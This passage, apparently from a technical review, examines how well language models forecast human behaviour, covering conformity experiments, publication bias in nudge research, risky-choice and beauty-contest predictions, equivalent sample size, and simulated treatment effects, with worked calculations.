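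Bond and Smith's *Culture and Conformity* (1996) combined 133 studies of this kind from 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Conformity also tended to be higher in collectivist countries, where people give shared goals more weight than personal ones. A revision guide, Save My Exams' *Two key studies of culture and its influence on behaviour*, lists the meta-analysis's average effects as 2.48 standard deviations in Fiji, 1.42 in Japan, 0.90 in the United States and 0.56 in France. Many of the studies differ in more than the country, for example in group size or whether the group's members are friends. In one Japanese experiment that Bond and Smith review, people conformed much more to friends than to strangers, but another found no such difference.

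Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's line-comparison experiment at the University of Bern. Each of the 210 participants was placed in a group with five people who were working with the researchers. When the group was wrong, participants also answered wrongly 33% of the time. This is close to Asch's figure and somewhat above the 25% average that Franzen and Mader cite from 44 strict replications in Bond and Smith's collection. The rate ranged from 10% to 47% depending on which lines were being compared.

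Half of the participants earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and their error rate was 25%, so a small reward reduced conformity without removing it. Earlier experiments with incentives had mixed results. Franzen and Mader describe one with 90 participants in which a reward halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. In another, 391 people answered trivia questions online while seeing the most popular answer, and they followed the majority more often when correct answers paid more. These results make sense if people conform on easy questions to avoid standing out, and on hard questions because other people's answers are useful information. A reward would discourage the first kind of conformity and encourage the second. A model that assumes higher stakes make people more independent would therefore be right about easy questions but wrong about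 hard ones.

Franzen and Mader also asked participants five political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power. On the union question, 72% of participants said yes when the rest of the group did, compared with 29% when the group said no. The difference averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions. Franzen and Mader treat this as similar to the 33% error rate for lines, but the 38 points are the gap between pressure to say yes and pressure to say no, and no participants answered without pressure. If half of them would have supported the unions without it, pressure in either direction changed the share saying yes by only about 22 points. Participants also answered publicly, so the results don't show whether anyone's private opinion changed.

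### Telling people what others do

An assistant can usually only tell users what other people do, which has much less effect than pressure from a group in the same room. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) combined 89 randomized studies with 85,759 participants. Some messages told people how many others had attended a health check, for instance, and others told doctors that they prescribed more antibiotics than most of their colleagues. The average effect on health behavior was 0.1 standard deviations, and it disappeared when the researchers corrected for unpublished results. The type of message, how it was delivered and who received it made no significant difference.

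One reason for the contrast with Asch may be that nobody is watching when a person ignores a letter. Another may be that the outcome is an action that takes effort, often weeks later, whereas Asch's participants only had to say a number. What people say they will do generally changes more than what they do. Webb and Sheeran (2006) reviewed 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior by 0.36.

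### Nudges and publication bias

A nudge changes how a choice is presented while keeping the options open and the financial incentives largely unchanged. Examples include a reminder, a simpler letter or a different default. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 447 effects from 212 publications, Mertens and colleagues reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalyzed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) and estimated an average of 0.04.

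Publication bias means that studies with striking results are more likely to reach print than studies without them. Suppose that a letter raises the share of people who book a vaccination from 20% to 21.4%, a true effect of 1.4 percentage points. A trial with 484 people in each group has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 484) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 points

By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is about 5 points here. Around 8% of such trials would find a significant positive effect by luck, with an average estimate of about 6.2 points. If journals published only those trials, readers would conclude that the letter was more than four times as effective as it is. With 10,006 people per group, the threshold falls to about 1.1 points. Roughly 70% of trials would reach it, with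 an average estimate of 1.7 points, so publishing only significant results would exaggerate the letter's effect only a little.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials from academic journals with all the eligible trials that two large American "nudge units" had run for government agencies, 126 trials with 23 million people. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 in the government trials. The 2020 working paper gives the median size of a treatment group as 484 in the journals and 10,006 in the government trials. The nudge units kept records of every trial, whatever the result. More than four times as many journal papers had a best result just above the threshold for significance as just below it.

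According to the published version of the study, publication bias, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges. Academic trials more often used in-person contact, while government agencies mostly sent letters and emails. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) argues that averages like the 8.7-point figure are often meaningless, because they include studies that don't validly test the question and combine results that can't be compared.

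People who know the published literature overestimate the effects of nudges, as one would expect a model trained on it to do. When DellaVigna and Linos asked forecasters to predict the average effect in the government trials, the median answer was 4 points, almost three times the true figure. People who worked on nudges in practice came much closer, with a median of 1.95 points.

Researchers still dispute whether the average nudge in the Mertens data has any effect. Despite its title, the analysis by Maier and colleagues finds the data almost equally compatible with a zero and a nonzero average. Using only the most precise estimate from each study, they found weak evidence of an effect, estimated at 0.11 standard deviations. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages of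 −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They stress that effects vary widely around any such average. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a later synthesis of 14 meta-analyses in which the average was 0.27 before correction, 0.29 under one correction and 0.004 under another.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero averages depend on the correction models' assumption that true effects follow a bell curve. Since 91% of the observed effects are positive, a bell curve centered near zero implies that many negative results are missing. But the same data would appear if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked very well and hardly any backfired. The published results alone can't distinguish these two possibilities. The post estimates that effects in the intended direction average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. These estimates are less informative than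 they sound, because the positive half of any spread-out distribution has a positive average. The government trials are better evidence, since no results are missing from them, and they show a small positive average for the letters and emails that agencies typically send.

When checking a model, the average effect of nudges matters less than the effect of a particular nudge on a particular outcome, and even that depends on how the outcome is measured. The largest effect in the Mertens data, 3.08 standard deviations, comes from a cafeteria study in which customers ate more when they got larger portions. Customers who finished the main dish all received the same score, which made the spread artificially small and inflated the effect. When the researchers measured calories for the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8 standard deviations.

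### Pressure from machines

All of these experiments measured how people respond to other people. Experiments on whether people respond the same way to AI systems, which is a separate question from what they expect of an AI, have had mixed results. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier et al., 2013), either a person or a small humanoid robot told participants to keep renaming computer files, a tedious task. The share who continued to the end of the session was 86% with the person and 46% with the robot. But Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) put a humanoid robot in the experimenter's role in a shortened version of Milgram's study, and 90% of participants obeyed it throughout, about as many as obeyed a person.

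*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer and colleagues, 2018) reports a version of Asch's task with a group of robots. Adults conformed to other people but not to the robots, while children aged seven to nine often repeated the robots' wrong answers. Simple, toy-like robots may influence people less than a chatbot they already rely on for advice.

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib and colleagues, 2024) tested written advice, which is closer to how most people encounter AI. Participants read the advice before a die-rolling task in which they could earn more by lying. Advice that encouraged lying made people more dishonest, and AI-written advice had as much effect as human-written advice, even when readers knew which they were reading. Together, these experiments don't support assuming that a machine's influence is always weaker than a person's by a fixed amount. A researcher who wants to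 check what a chatbot assumes about its own influence needs experiments in which a chatbot is the source.

### Choosing results to compare a model with

Textbook figures often come from the first published study of an effect, and first results tend to be too large. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 psychological findings and found a median effect of 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original studies. In the first Many Labs project, however, effects of anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates toward it, were larger than in the original study. Two other findings in that project did not replicate, including the finding that seeing an American flag makes people more conservative. A model that predicts no effect of flags would therefore be right, even though its prediction contradicts the original paper.

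Preregistration helps because researchers who publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data can't later pick whichever analysis gives the best result. Estimates from a small sample are still imprecise, and the calculation above shows how many people a trial needs to detect an effect of one or two points. Preregistration and sample size both matter more for modest effects, such as those of letters, than for larger ones like Asch's.

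The participants should also resemble the people the system will deal with, because the line experiments show that conformity differs between countries. Many Labs found that results varied far more between effects than between samples, which suggests that some findings hold across populations, but most of its samples came from relatively rich Western societies. Results from Swiss students aren't enough to establish what an assistant should expect from retired people in Japan.

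Finally, the results must be absent from the model's training data, especially when the model is forecasting effects. This conflicts with the wish for well-replicated evidence, because the most studied effects are also the most written about. The full text of the disease problem is on public websites, including the percentages, so a model that answers "72% and 22%" may only be repeating them. When DellaVigna and Linos collected the records of the nudge units, 87% of the trials had not appeared in any paper. Records like these make good tests as long as they stay unpublished. Otherwise, researchers can run a new preregistered experiment that tests a familiar effect in a new scenario, and collect the model's forecast before they have the results.

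## Predictions of individual choices and of moves in games

A model's forecast of what people will do is easier to interpret than its own choice, because the forecast doesn't depend on how much the model values the outcome. Researchers can compare the forecast with records of what people did. Many such records exist for gambles and simple games, where the rational answer is also easy to calculate. But if a forecast is too close to the rational answer, the model may expect people to be more rational than they are, or it may have solved the problem itself and reported its own solution.

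### Choices between gambles

Liu and colleagues used choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems in which people chose between two gambling machines. At least 15 participants answered each problem, five times each. The researchers analyzed the 9,831 problems that stated every probability and showed participants the results of their choices. They had five language models from 2024 predict which machine a person would choose, either immediately or after reasoning step by step.

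A forecast can reveal what the forecaster assumes about people's attitude to risk. In an invented problem of this kind, machine A pays $16 for certain, and machine B pays either $36 or nothing, with equal probability. The expected value of A is 16 and that of B is 0.5 × 36 = 18, so a forecaster who assumes that people maximize expected value predicts B. Many people dislike risk, however. A second forecaster could represent this simply by replacing each payoff with its square root, so that each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. A is then worth √16 = 4 and B is worth 0.5 × √36 = 3, so this forecaster predicts A. If 60% of participants choose A, the first forecaster is wrong about most of them, even though B has the higher expected value.

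When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with expected-value maximization, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. GPT-4o and the expected-value rule each picked one machine per problem, so 0.94 means that they agreed on about 97% of problems. The 0.48 corresponds to about 74% agreement if it is based on the machine that most participants chose, as the reported numbers suggest. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of only 0.61 with people's actual choices, and the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 0.64.

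The models were also wrong about the size of the majorities. In a second task, they forecast the percentage of people who would choose each machine. After step-by-step reasoning, the mean squared error (the average of the squared differences between forecast and actual shares) was 0.12 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.13 for GPT-4o. A useful baseline is a forecaster who answers "50%" every time. Liu and colleagues don't report its error, but their other results imply it. If the actual shares average about 50%, a forecast that always names one machine has a mean squared error of

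s² + 0.25 − r × s

where s is the standard deviation of the shares and r is the correlation between forecasts and shares. Only a value of s near 0.22 fits the step-by-step results of all five models. Always answering "50%" would therefore give an error of about 0.22² ≈ 0.05, less than half that of either model. The models had some idea of which gambles people prefer, but they expected far more agreement among people than there was.

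When GPT-4o answered immediately, the correlation between its predictions and expected value dropped to 0.28, and the correlation with people's choices dropped to 0.48. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of decision-making to GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers. Under the best-fitting theory, most of the model's predictions assumed that people weigh probabilities correctly, but some assumed that people ignore probabilities altogether. If the chance of winning $36 in the example fell to 10%, the expected value of B would be only $3.60, but a forecaster who ignored probabilities would average $36 and $0, get $18, and still predict B. The same model's predictions can therefore appear to rest on two different theories of people, depending on whether it reasons before answering.

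### Misjudging people or solving the problem

The wording of the task may have encouraged rational answers. According to the prompt, the person chose "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which a model could take as an instruction to calculate. The wording was the same when models answered immediately, so it can't be the whole explanation, but it may have mattered once they started to reason.

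In a third task, the models chose a machine themselves. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its choices had a correlation of 0.93 with expected value, almost the same as the correlation for its predictions of other people's choices. Liu and colleagues describe this task as simulating participants, but the prompt contains the question "Which machine do you choose?" and no mention of a participant, so the task measures the model's own leanings. The similarity between the two correlations suggests that GPT-4o predicted people's choices by working out the best choice.

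GPT-4o could also predict less rational behavior. When the prompt described the chooser as a monkey, the correlation between the model's predictions and expected value fell to 0.87, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for men and women of various ages. The monkey predictions also matched real human choices better, with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for the predictions about people. Since the model could evidently give other answers, this is some evidence that its expectations about people are mistaken.

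Expected value is also an imperfect standard of rationality here. According to the prompts, participants received 10% of the machine's payout as a bonus, or no bonus if the payout was negative. A machine that pays $40 or takes $50 with equal probability has an expected value of −$5, but the expected bonus is 0.5 × $4 = $2, so choosing it over a machine that pays nothing is sensible. Some choices counted as irrational may therefore have been reasonable under these rules.

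### Inferring preferences from choices

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. They adapted an experiment by Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp (2017) in which participants saw 47 choices another person had made between bags of colored candy. The participants ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular color. The models compared the choices two at a time, and the researchers combined the answers into a ranking.

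The rational benchmark starts with a forward model in which people usually, but not always, choose the bag they value most:

P(choosing bag j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

U_j is the total value of the candies in bag j, exp(x) is 2.718 raised to the power x, and the sum covers all the bags on offer. Suppose someone picks a bag with one black candy over a bag with four candies of other colors, each worth 1. If the black candy is also worth 1, the probability of this choice is 2.7 / (2.7 + 54.6), or about 5%. If it is worth 4, the probability is 50%. By Bayes' rule, seeing this choice multiplies the odds of the higher value over the lower one by about ten. If only one bag is on offer, taking it gives no information about the candy's value, because the probability is 1 either way.

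GPT-4o's step-by-step ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking, and the human ranking correlated at 0.98 with the best rational models. In a second version, the choices were between sets of electric shocks, and people's rankings followed the rational models less closely. GPT-4o's ranking correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with any rational model (0.74 at most), so it also shared some of people's departures from rationality.

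The two sets of results are consistent if people overestimate each other's rationality. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than those others actually are. A model that learned from human writing may have picked up how people think about each other instead of how they behave. But Liu and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict other people's choices in the choices13k gambles, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o overestimates people's rationality more than other people do.

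The figure of 0.97 measures how closely the model agreed with other observers, not whether it was right about anyone's preferences. The experiment never checked which candies the choosers liked. An assistant that draws conclusions from a user's hurried choice could make the same mistake as a human observer.

### Newer models

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gave newer models a different task, a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. GPT-5.2 took the gamble 99% of the time when it had the higher expected value and 3% of the time when it had the lower one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 84% and 11%. When the expected values were equal, both models leaned toward the sure amount, as people often do. GPT-5.2 took the gamble 28% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it 32% of the time. In GPT-5.2, this preference for certainty had little effect when one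 option had the higher expected value. The experiment recorded the models' own choices and didn't ask them to predict people's. If newer models still predict people's choices by working out the best option, their predictions will be too rational as well.

Training in reasoning may explain part of the pattern. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that models fall into two groups, reasoning and conversational, when making their own risky choices. Comparisons of related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a main cause of the difference. Asking for an explanation changed the choices of all the models, but affected the conversational ones more. This resembles the gap Liu and colleagues found between immediate and step-by-step answers.

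*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test of forecasts, compared 20 models with records of economic games and personality surveys. In one task, a model saw a person's earlier moves in a game and predicted the next one. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best model, Claude Opus 5, was off by 17.7 points on average. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 22.0 points and the older GPT-4.1 by 18.1. These errors don't show whether the models overestimated people's rationality.

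Most models predict too little variation between people. Averaged over games and surveys, the standard deviation of predictions from the highest-ranked general-purpose models was only 53% to 70% of that of the human answers. Centaur, a model with additional training on psychology experiments, reached 93%, but it was much worse at predicting individuals. A model can predict the average person's response well and still misrepresent a population. If half of patients respond well to blunt advice and half respond badly, a model that predicts a mild reaction from everyone will be wrong about nearly all of them.

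### The beauty contest

Games add a complication, because the best move depends on what the other players do. In a "p-beauty contest", everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction p of the average wins. Suppose p is 2/3 and five players pick 50, 45, 33, 22 and 0. The average is 30, the target is 20, and the player who picked 22 wins.

A player who expects the others to average 50 should pick about 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 should pick about 22, and the next step gives about 15. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own number. To win, a player must accurately estimate how far the others will reason. The player who picked 0 in the example lost because the others had not reasoned that far.

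Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave five models 16 versions of this game from earlier experiments with people, running each version 50 times per model. In a version with p = 1/2, students had picked 27 on average, while the models' averages ranged from 2 to 20. The models also picked lower numbers than people in most of the other versions with a known human average. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models play in a more sophisticated way than people and tend to assume more sophistication in their competitors than people do.

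The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. If students average 27 and p is 1/2, the winning number is about 13.5. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 12.7, which is far below the students' average but close to the winning number. A better estimate of the average a model expects is its own number divided by p, provided that it is trying to win and its number has little effect on the average. The table shows this estimate for the four 18-player versions for which Alekseenko and colleagues report a human average.

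| | Students, p = 1/2 | Students, p = 2/3 | First-year economics students, p = 2/3 | Game theory conference audience, p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual human average | 27 | 37 | 29 | 19 |
| Expected by Claude Sonnet 4 | 25 | 24 | 31 | 23 |
| Expected by GPT-4o | 41 | 33 | 39 | 31 |
| Expected by GPT-4o mini | 39 | 33 | 36 | 32 |
| Expected by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 22 | 35 | 11 |
| Expected by Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 4 | 24 | 1 |

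In 9 of the 20 comparisons, the model played as if people would pick higher numbers than they did, which means it underestimated how far they reason. Only Llama 4 Maverick overestimated how far people reason in every version. On this reading, the models share no general tendency to overestimate their opponents.

The results can also be read another way, because the prompt stated that each model had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model that took this as an instruction to play as a typical student should have picked about 27 in the first version, but all five picked lower numbers. If the models took it that way, they imitated students poorly, whatever they expected of their opponents. Asking each model to state the average it expected, separately from its own move, would help distinguish the two readings.

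The same problem weakens what looks like good evidence that the models have a theory of people. All five models picked lower numbers against opponents who had scored well on a test of careful thinking than against those who had scored badly. When p was 1/2, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 5 against the first group and 21 against the second. A player who expects skilled opponents to reason further should make this adjustment. But the prompt also gave the model the same abilities as its opponents, so it may have been playing a more skilled character.

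In the two-player version, the best choice doesn't depend on what a player expects of the opponent. With p = 2/3, the lower of two numbers always wins. If the players pick 20 and 30, for instance, the target is about 16.7, and 20 is closer. Picking 0 therefore never does worse than picking any other number, whatever the opponent picks. Against first-year students, the models averaged between 19 and 26, and none of their explanations in the two-player games included this argument. The models failed to analyze the game, so their choices are not evidence of what they expect of people. People often miss this argument too. In the original experiment, 10% of students and 37% of a professional audience picked 0.

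Some of the inferred expectations also depend on wording. Llama 4 Maverick's answers averaged 2 in the first version of the game, 10 when Alekseenko and colleagues paraphrased the instructions, and 0 when they presented the game as a television show. These answers imply that it expected the same students to average 4, 20 and 0. GPT-4o's answers varied much less, averaging between 20 and 22.

### Evidence from other games

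Other studies differ on whether models play better than people. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports that models in a beauty contest reasoned through at most one step, fewer than human participants did in earlier studies. Alekseenko and colleagues mention a similar result from a game in which players request sums of money.

*Not Yet* (2026) describes tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields and win each one where they send more than their opponent. No single plan is best, so a player has to anticipate the range of plans others will use. More than 200 people took part, and they outperformed the models. Many of the models' plans resembled simple templates, while people more often used rules of thumb of intermediate complexity that suited their opponents.

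Huang and colleagues had newer models play the beauty contest against recorded human players. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 won most often, in 17% of sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%, although it correctly answered 95% of questions from an international economics contest, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1. Knowing economics evidently doesn't guarantee success against real players. But a win rate doesn't show whether the numbers a model chose were too low or too high, and its meaning depends on group size, since a random player would win about 10% of the time in a group of ten.

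People may also play differently against an AI. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports an experiment in which more participants picked 0 in a beauty contest against language models than against other people. Most of them said they expected the models to reason all the way to 0. So a model that has correctly learned how people play against each other could still be wrong about how they will play against it.

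### Measuring knowledge of people in units of data

A correlation or an average error doesn't show how much a model knows about people, because some behavior is easy to predict and some is nearly random. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose a measure that takes this into account. They ask how much data on real people a conventional statistical method would need to predict as well as the language model does. This amount is the model's equivalent sample size:

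N* = the smallest N for which e_N ≤ e_LLM

Here e_LLM is the language model's average error, and e_N is the average error of the conventional method after training on N people. Suppose a language model is wrong in 24% of cases when it predicts whether someone owns a home. The conventional method is wrong in 30% of cases after training on 100 people, 26% after 400 and 24% after 700. If those are the only sizes tested, the equivalent sample size is 700.

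Gao and colleagues applied the measure to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households. They described each respondent to GPT-4 in words, including age, job, education, family and health, and asked it to predict one further fact. To limit contamination, they used survey data released in October 2024, after GPT-4's training data ended in April 2023. They compared GPT-4 with two conventional methods, a penalized regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The table gives lower bounds with 95% confidence, so the true values may be higher.

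| Outcome | GPT-4's error | Equivalent sample size, penalized regression | Equivalent sample size, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a home | 24% wrong | at least 676 people | at least 590 people |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | at least 59 | at least 41 |
| Hourly wage | typically off by $12.50 | at least 20 | at least 17 |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | at least 1 | at least 1 |

The results for smoking show why the measure is useful. GPT-4 mispredicted smoking slightly less often than home ownership, but its smoking predictions were not demonstrably better than those of a method based on data from one person. Few people smoke, so even a crude guess is usually right. If 12% of people smoke, copying one randomly chosen person's answer for everyone else is wrong only about 21% of the time (2 × 0.12 × 0.88).

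An equivalent sample size depends on the prompt and on the method used for comparison. A weak method needs more data to match the language model, which makes the model's predictions look better. The four outcomes are also facts about people's lives, not reactions to an AI system. GPT-4 could predict who tends to own a home without being able to predict how a homeowner would respond to mortgage advice. Gao and colleagues explain how to extend the measure to forecasts of treatment effects, but they don't report results for these.

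Another limitation of equivalent sample size is that it scores a model's forecasts exactly as given, so it can understate what a researcher could learn from them after a simple correction. In the gambles of Liu and colleagues, someone who had seen the results of only one problem could forecast the same split for all the others. The actual shares had a standard deviation of 0.22, so the mean squared error would be about 2 × 0.22² ≈ 0.10, lower than GPT-4 Turbo's 0.12 and GPT-4o's 0.13. Each model's equivalent sample size would therefore be a single problem. Yet the models' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual shares, so they contained information about which gambles are more popular, which a constant forecast does not. Moving the models' percentages closer to 50% would remove much of the error and keep that information.

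## Predictions of how much an intervention changes people

Researchers can also ask a language model to predict a treatment effect without running the experiment. For example, they can ask it how many more people will book an appointment after one letter than after another.

The usual method imitates the experiment. The researcher describes a person to the model, for instance a 42-year-old woman with a degree and conservative views. The model also gets the text that one group of participants read, and predicts how this person would answer the survey. The researcher repeats this for many people in each group and subtracts the averages:

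predicted effect = average simulated answer with the intervention − average simulated answer without it

A model can predict people's answers accurately and still be wrong about how much an intervention changes them. Suppose real support for a carbon tax averages 50 points out of 100 without a message and 53 with it. One model's simulated averages are 60 and 63. Both are 10 points too high, but the predicted effect of 3 points is correct. Another model's averages are 49 and 55, which are within 2 points of the real ones, but its predicted effect of 6 points is twice the real effect. The effect is the difference between the two averages, so an error that is the same in both cancels out, while errors in opposite directions add up.

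### Survey experiments

The best-known test of this method is *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and had GPT-4 simulate the participants. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the actual ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 from an earlier version of the study. The correlation was similarly high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so recall can't explain the result.

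GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the size of the effects, which a correlation doesn't register. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalyzed 156 comparisons from this archive for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. GPT-4's mean squared error was only 10% lower than that of predicting no effect every time. When they multiplied its predictions by a correction factor estimated from the other experiments, the error was 66% lower. If the best factor is λ and the corrected predictions reduce the error by a share S, the uncorrected ones reduce it by

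S × (1 − (1/λ − 1)²)

With S = 0.66, this equals 0.10 when λ is about 0.52, so GPT-4's predictions were roughly twice as large as they should have been. GPT-4 predicted well which interventions work better than others, but greatly overestimated how much they change people.

The results were weaker outside ordinary survey experiments. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions at once. The correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* reports that they were also low for field experiments, which measure behavior in everyday settings, and for differences in how demographic groups respond to an intervention. An assistant that adapts its advice to the user depends on predicting these group differences.

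Other tests also had mixed results. In *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's forecasts for one large study of emotions and gender had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to correctly predict the outcomes of 78% of 276 field experiments, but the predictions were less accurate for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so the models may have recalled some of the results.

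Exaggeration also produces false positives. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication, using simulated participants, of 156 psychology and management experiments. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human study had found none. A significant effect in simulated participants is therefore weak evidence that the effect exists in real people.

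### A climate experiment in 62 countries

Researchers often defend a simulation by showing that its answers look like people's answers. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether simulations that pass this check also predict effects well. They used a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries, who each received one of 11 interventions or none. One intervention told participants that 99% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Another asked them to write a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, measured by the number of trees (up to eight) participants got planted by working on an online task.

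Three small models received a description of each participant, including age, country, education, possessions and politics, and predicted that person's answers. Li and Ji compared the models' predictions with those of two conventional regressions. The table gives average errors in points, with all outcomes on a 0 to 100 scale.

| | Error on individual answers | Error on treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
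| Linear regression | 23.0 | 4.4 |
| Penalized regression (LASSO) | 23.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.3 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.5 | 8.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.1 | 9.1 |

The language models' average error was 1.07 times that of the regressions on individual answers and 2.10 times on treatment effects. Two methods can therefore be almost equally good at predicting answers and very different at predicting effects. The comparison on effects favors the regressions, because Li and Ji fitted them to human data from every group, including people who had received each intervention. Nobody has such data before running an experiment, so the ratio doesn't show that a regression could have forecast the effects. The measured human effects are also imprecise, since each group had only about 80 people in an average country, and even a perfect forecast would have missed them by a few points.

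The prompt that best simulates people's answers can be worse at predicting an intervention's effects. Researchers who don't yet know the real effects have to choose a prompt by some other standard, so Li and Ji chose the one that was most accurate on the control group. This prompt showed the model how six similar participants had answered. It increased the error on effects in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome, and Claude 3 Haiku's error on the action outcome rose from 8 points to 44. Another prompt had the model work through a person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting an answer. It reduced the error on effects in 8 of the 9 combinations, although it didn't consistently improve predictions of individual answers.

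### A false assumption about belief and action

GPT-4o mini's simulated answers in effect assumed that people act on their beliefs about climate change, but in this task the real participants mostly didn't. Among them, the correlation between belief in climate change and action was 0.11, so belief accounted for about 1% of the variation in action. In the simulated answers, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values, which corresponds to 15% and 56% of the variation. Li and Ji collected the predictions for belief and action in separate runs, so the model wasn't just keeping its answers consistent within one conversation.

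The same assumption affected the predicted effects. Across countries in the human data, an intervention's effect on belief was almost uncorrelated with its effect on action (−0.03). With the values prompt, the correlation between the simulated effects was 0.82. A campaign planner who relied on this simulation would conclude that persuading people about climate change is enough to get them to act.

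Li and Ji then edited three of the interventions to see whether the predictions depended on how persuasive the text was. They paraphrased each text, removed its persuasive content, or reversed its argument. In the reversed message about scientists, for instance, 99% of them agreed that climate change has mainly natural causes. This reversal reduced GPT-4o mini's overestimate of the effect on belief by 4.5 points and on policy support by 3.7 points, as expected if the model responds to the content. The bias in the predicted effect on action showed no sensible pattern, changing by −0.4 points after the paraphrase, +3.5 after the removal and −1.3 after the reversal. No real participants read the edited texts, so this experiment can test the predictions' coherence but not their accuracy.

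Telling the model that belief and behavior are distinct didn't solve the problem. An instruction to infer them separately increased the error for action by 2 to 3 points for all three interventions. A reminder that behavior often changes less than attitudes reduced the error by 2 points for the message about scientists but increased it by 8 points for an exercise in which participants imagined their future selves. The false assumption can't be the only source of error, because the values prompt linked belief and action most closely yet gave the most accurate effects overall. Li and Ji suggest that the models also fail to capture how a particular intervention leads to a particular behavior.

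Their results come from small, older models and one topic. They repeated the main comparison on two other climate experiments, in 12 and 27 countries, and again found that prompts with more realistic answers did not reliably predict effects more accurately. In the 12-country experiment, the prompt with the least accurate individual answers had by far the smallest error on effects, at 4 points, compared with 27 for the basic prompt.

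### Comparing a simulation with a prediction of no effect

Researchers also validate simulations by testing whether the simulated effect is close enough to the human one. They choose a margin in advance, and the simulation passes if the 90% interval for the difference between the two effects lies entirely inside it. Shao and colleagues point out that a simulation can pass such a test without responding to the intervention at all. Their check uses a zero reference, a mock prediction that every intervention does nothing. Its error is simply the size of the human effect, so it passes whenever

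|human effect| + 1.645 × standard error < margin

The number 1.645 appears because a 90% interval extends that many standard errors on either side of an estimate. For a human effect of 0.08 standard deviations, a standard error of 0.05 and a margin of 0.20, the left side is

0.08 + 1.645 × 0.05 = 0.162

This is below 0.20, so a prediction of "no effect" passes the test. A simulation that passes may be accurate, but the test can't distinguish it from one that ignores the intervention.

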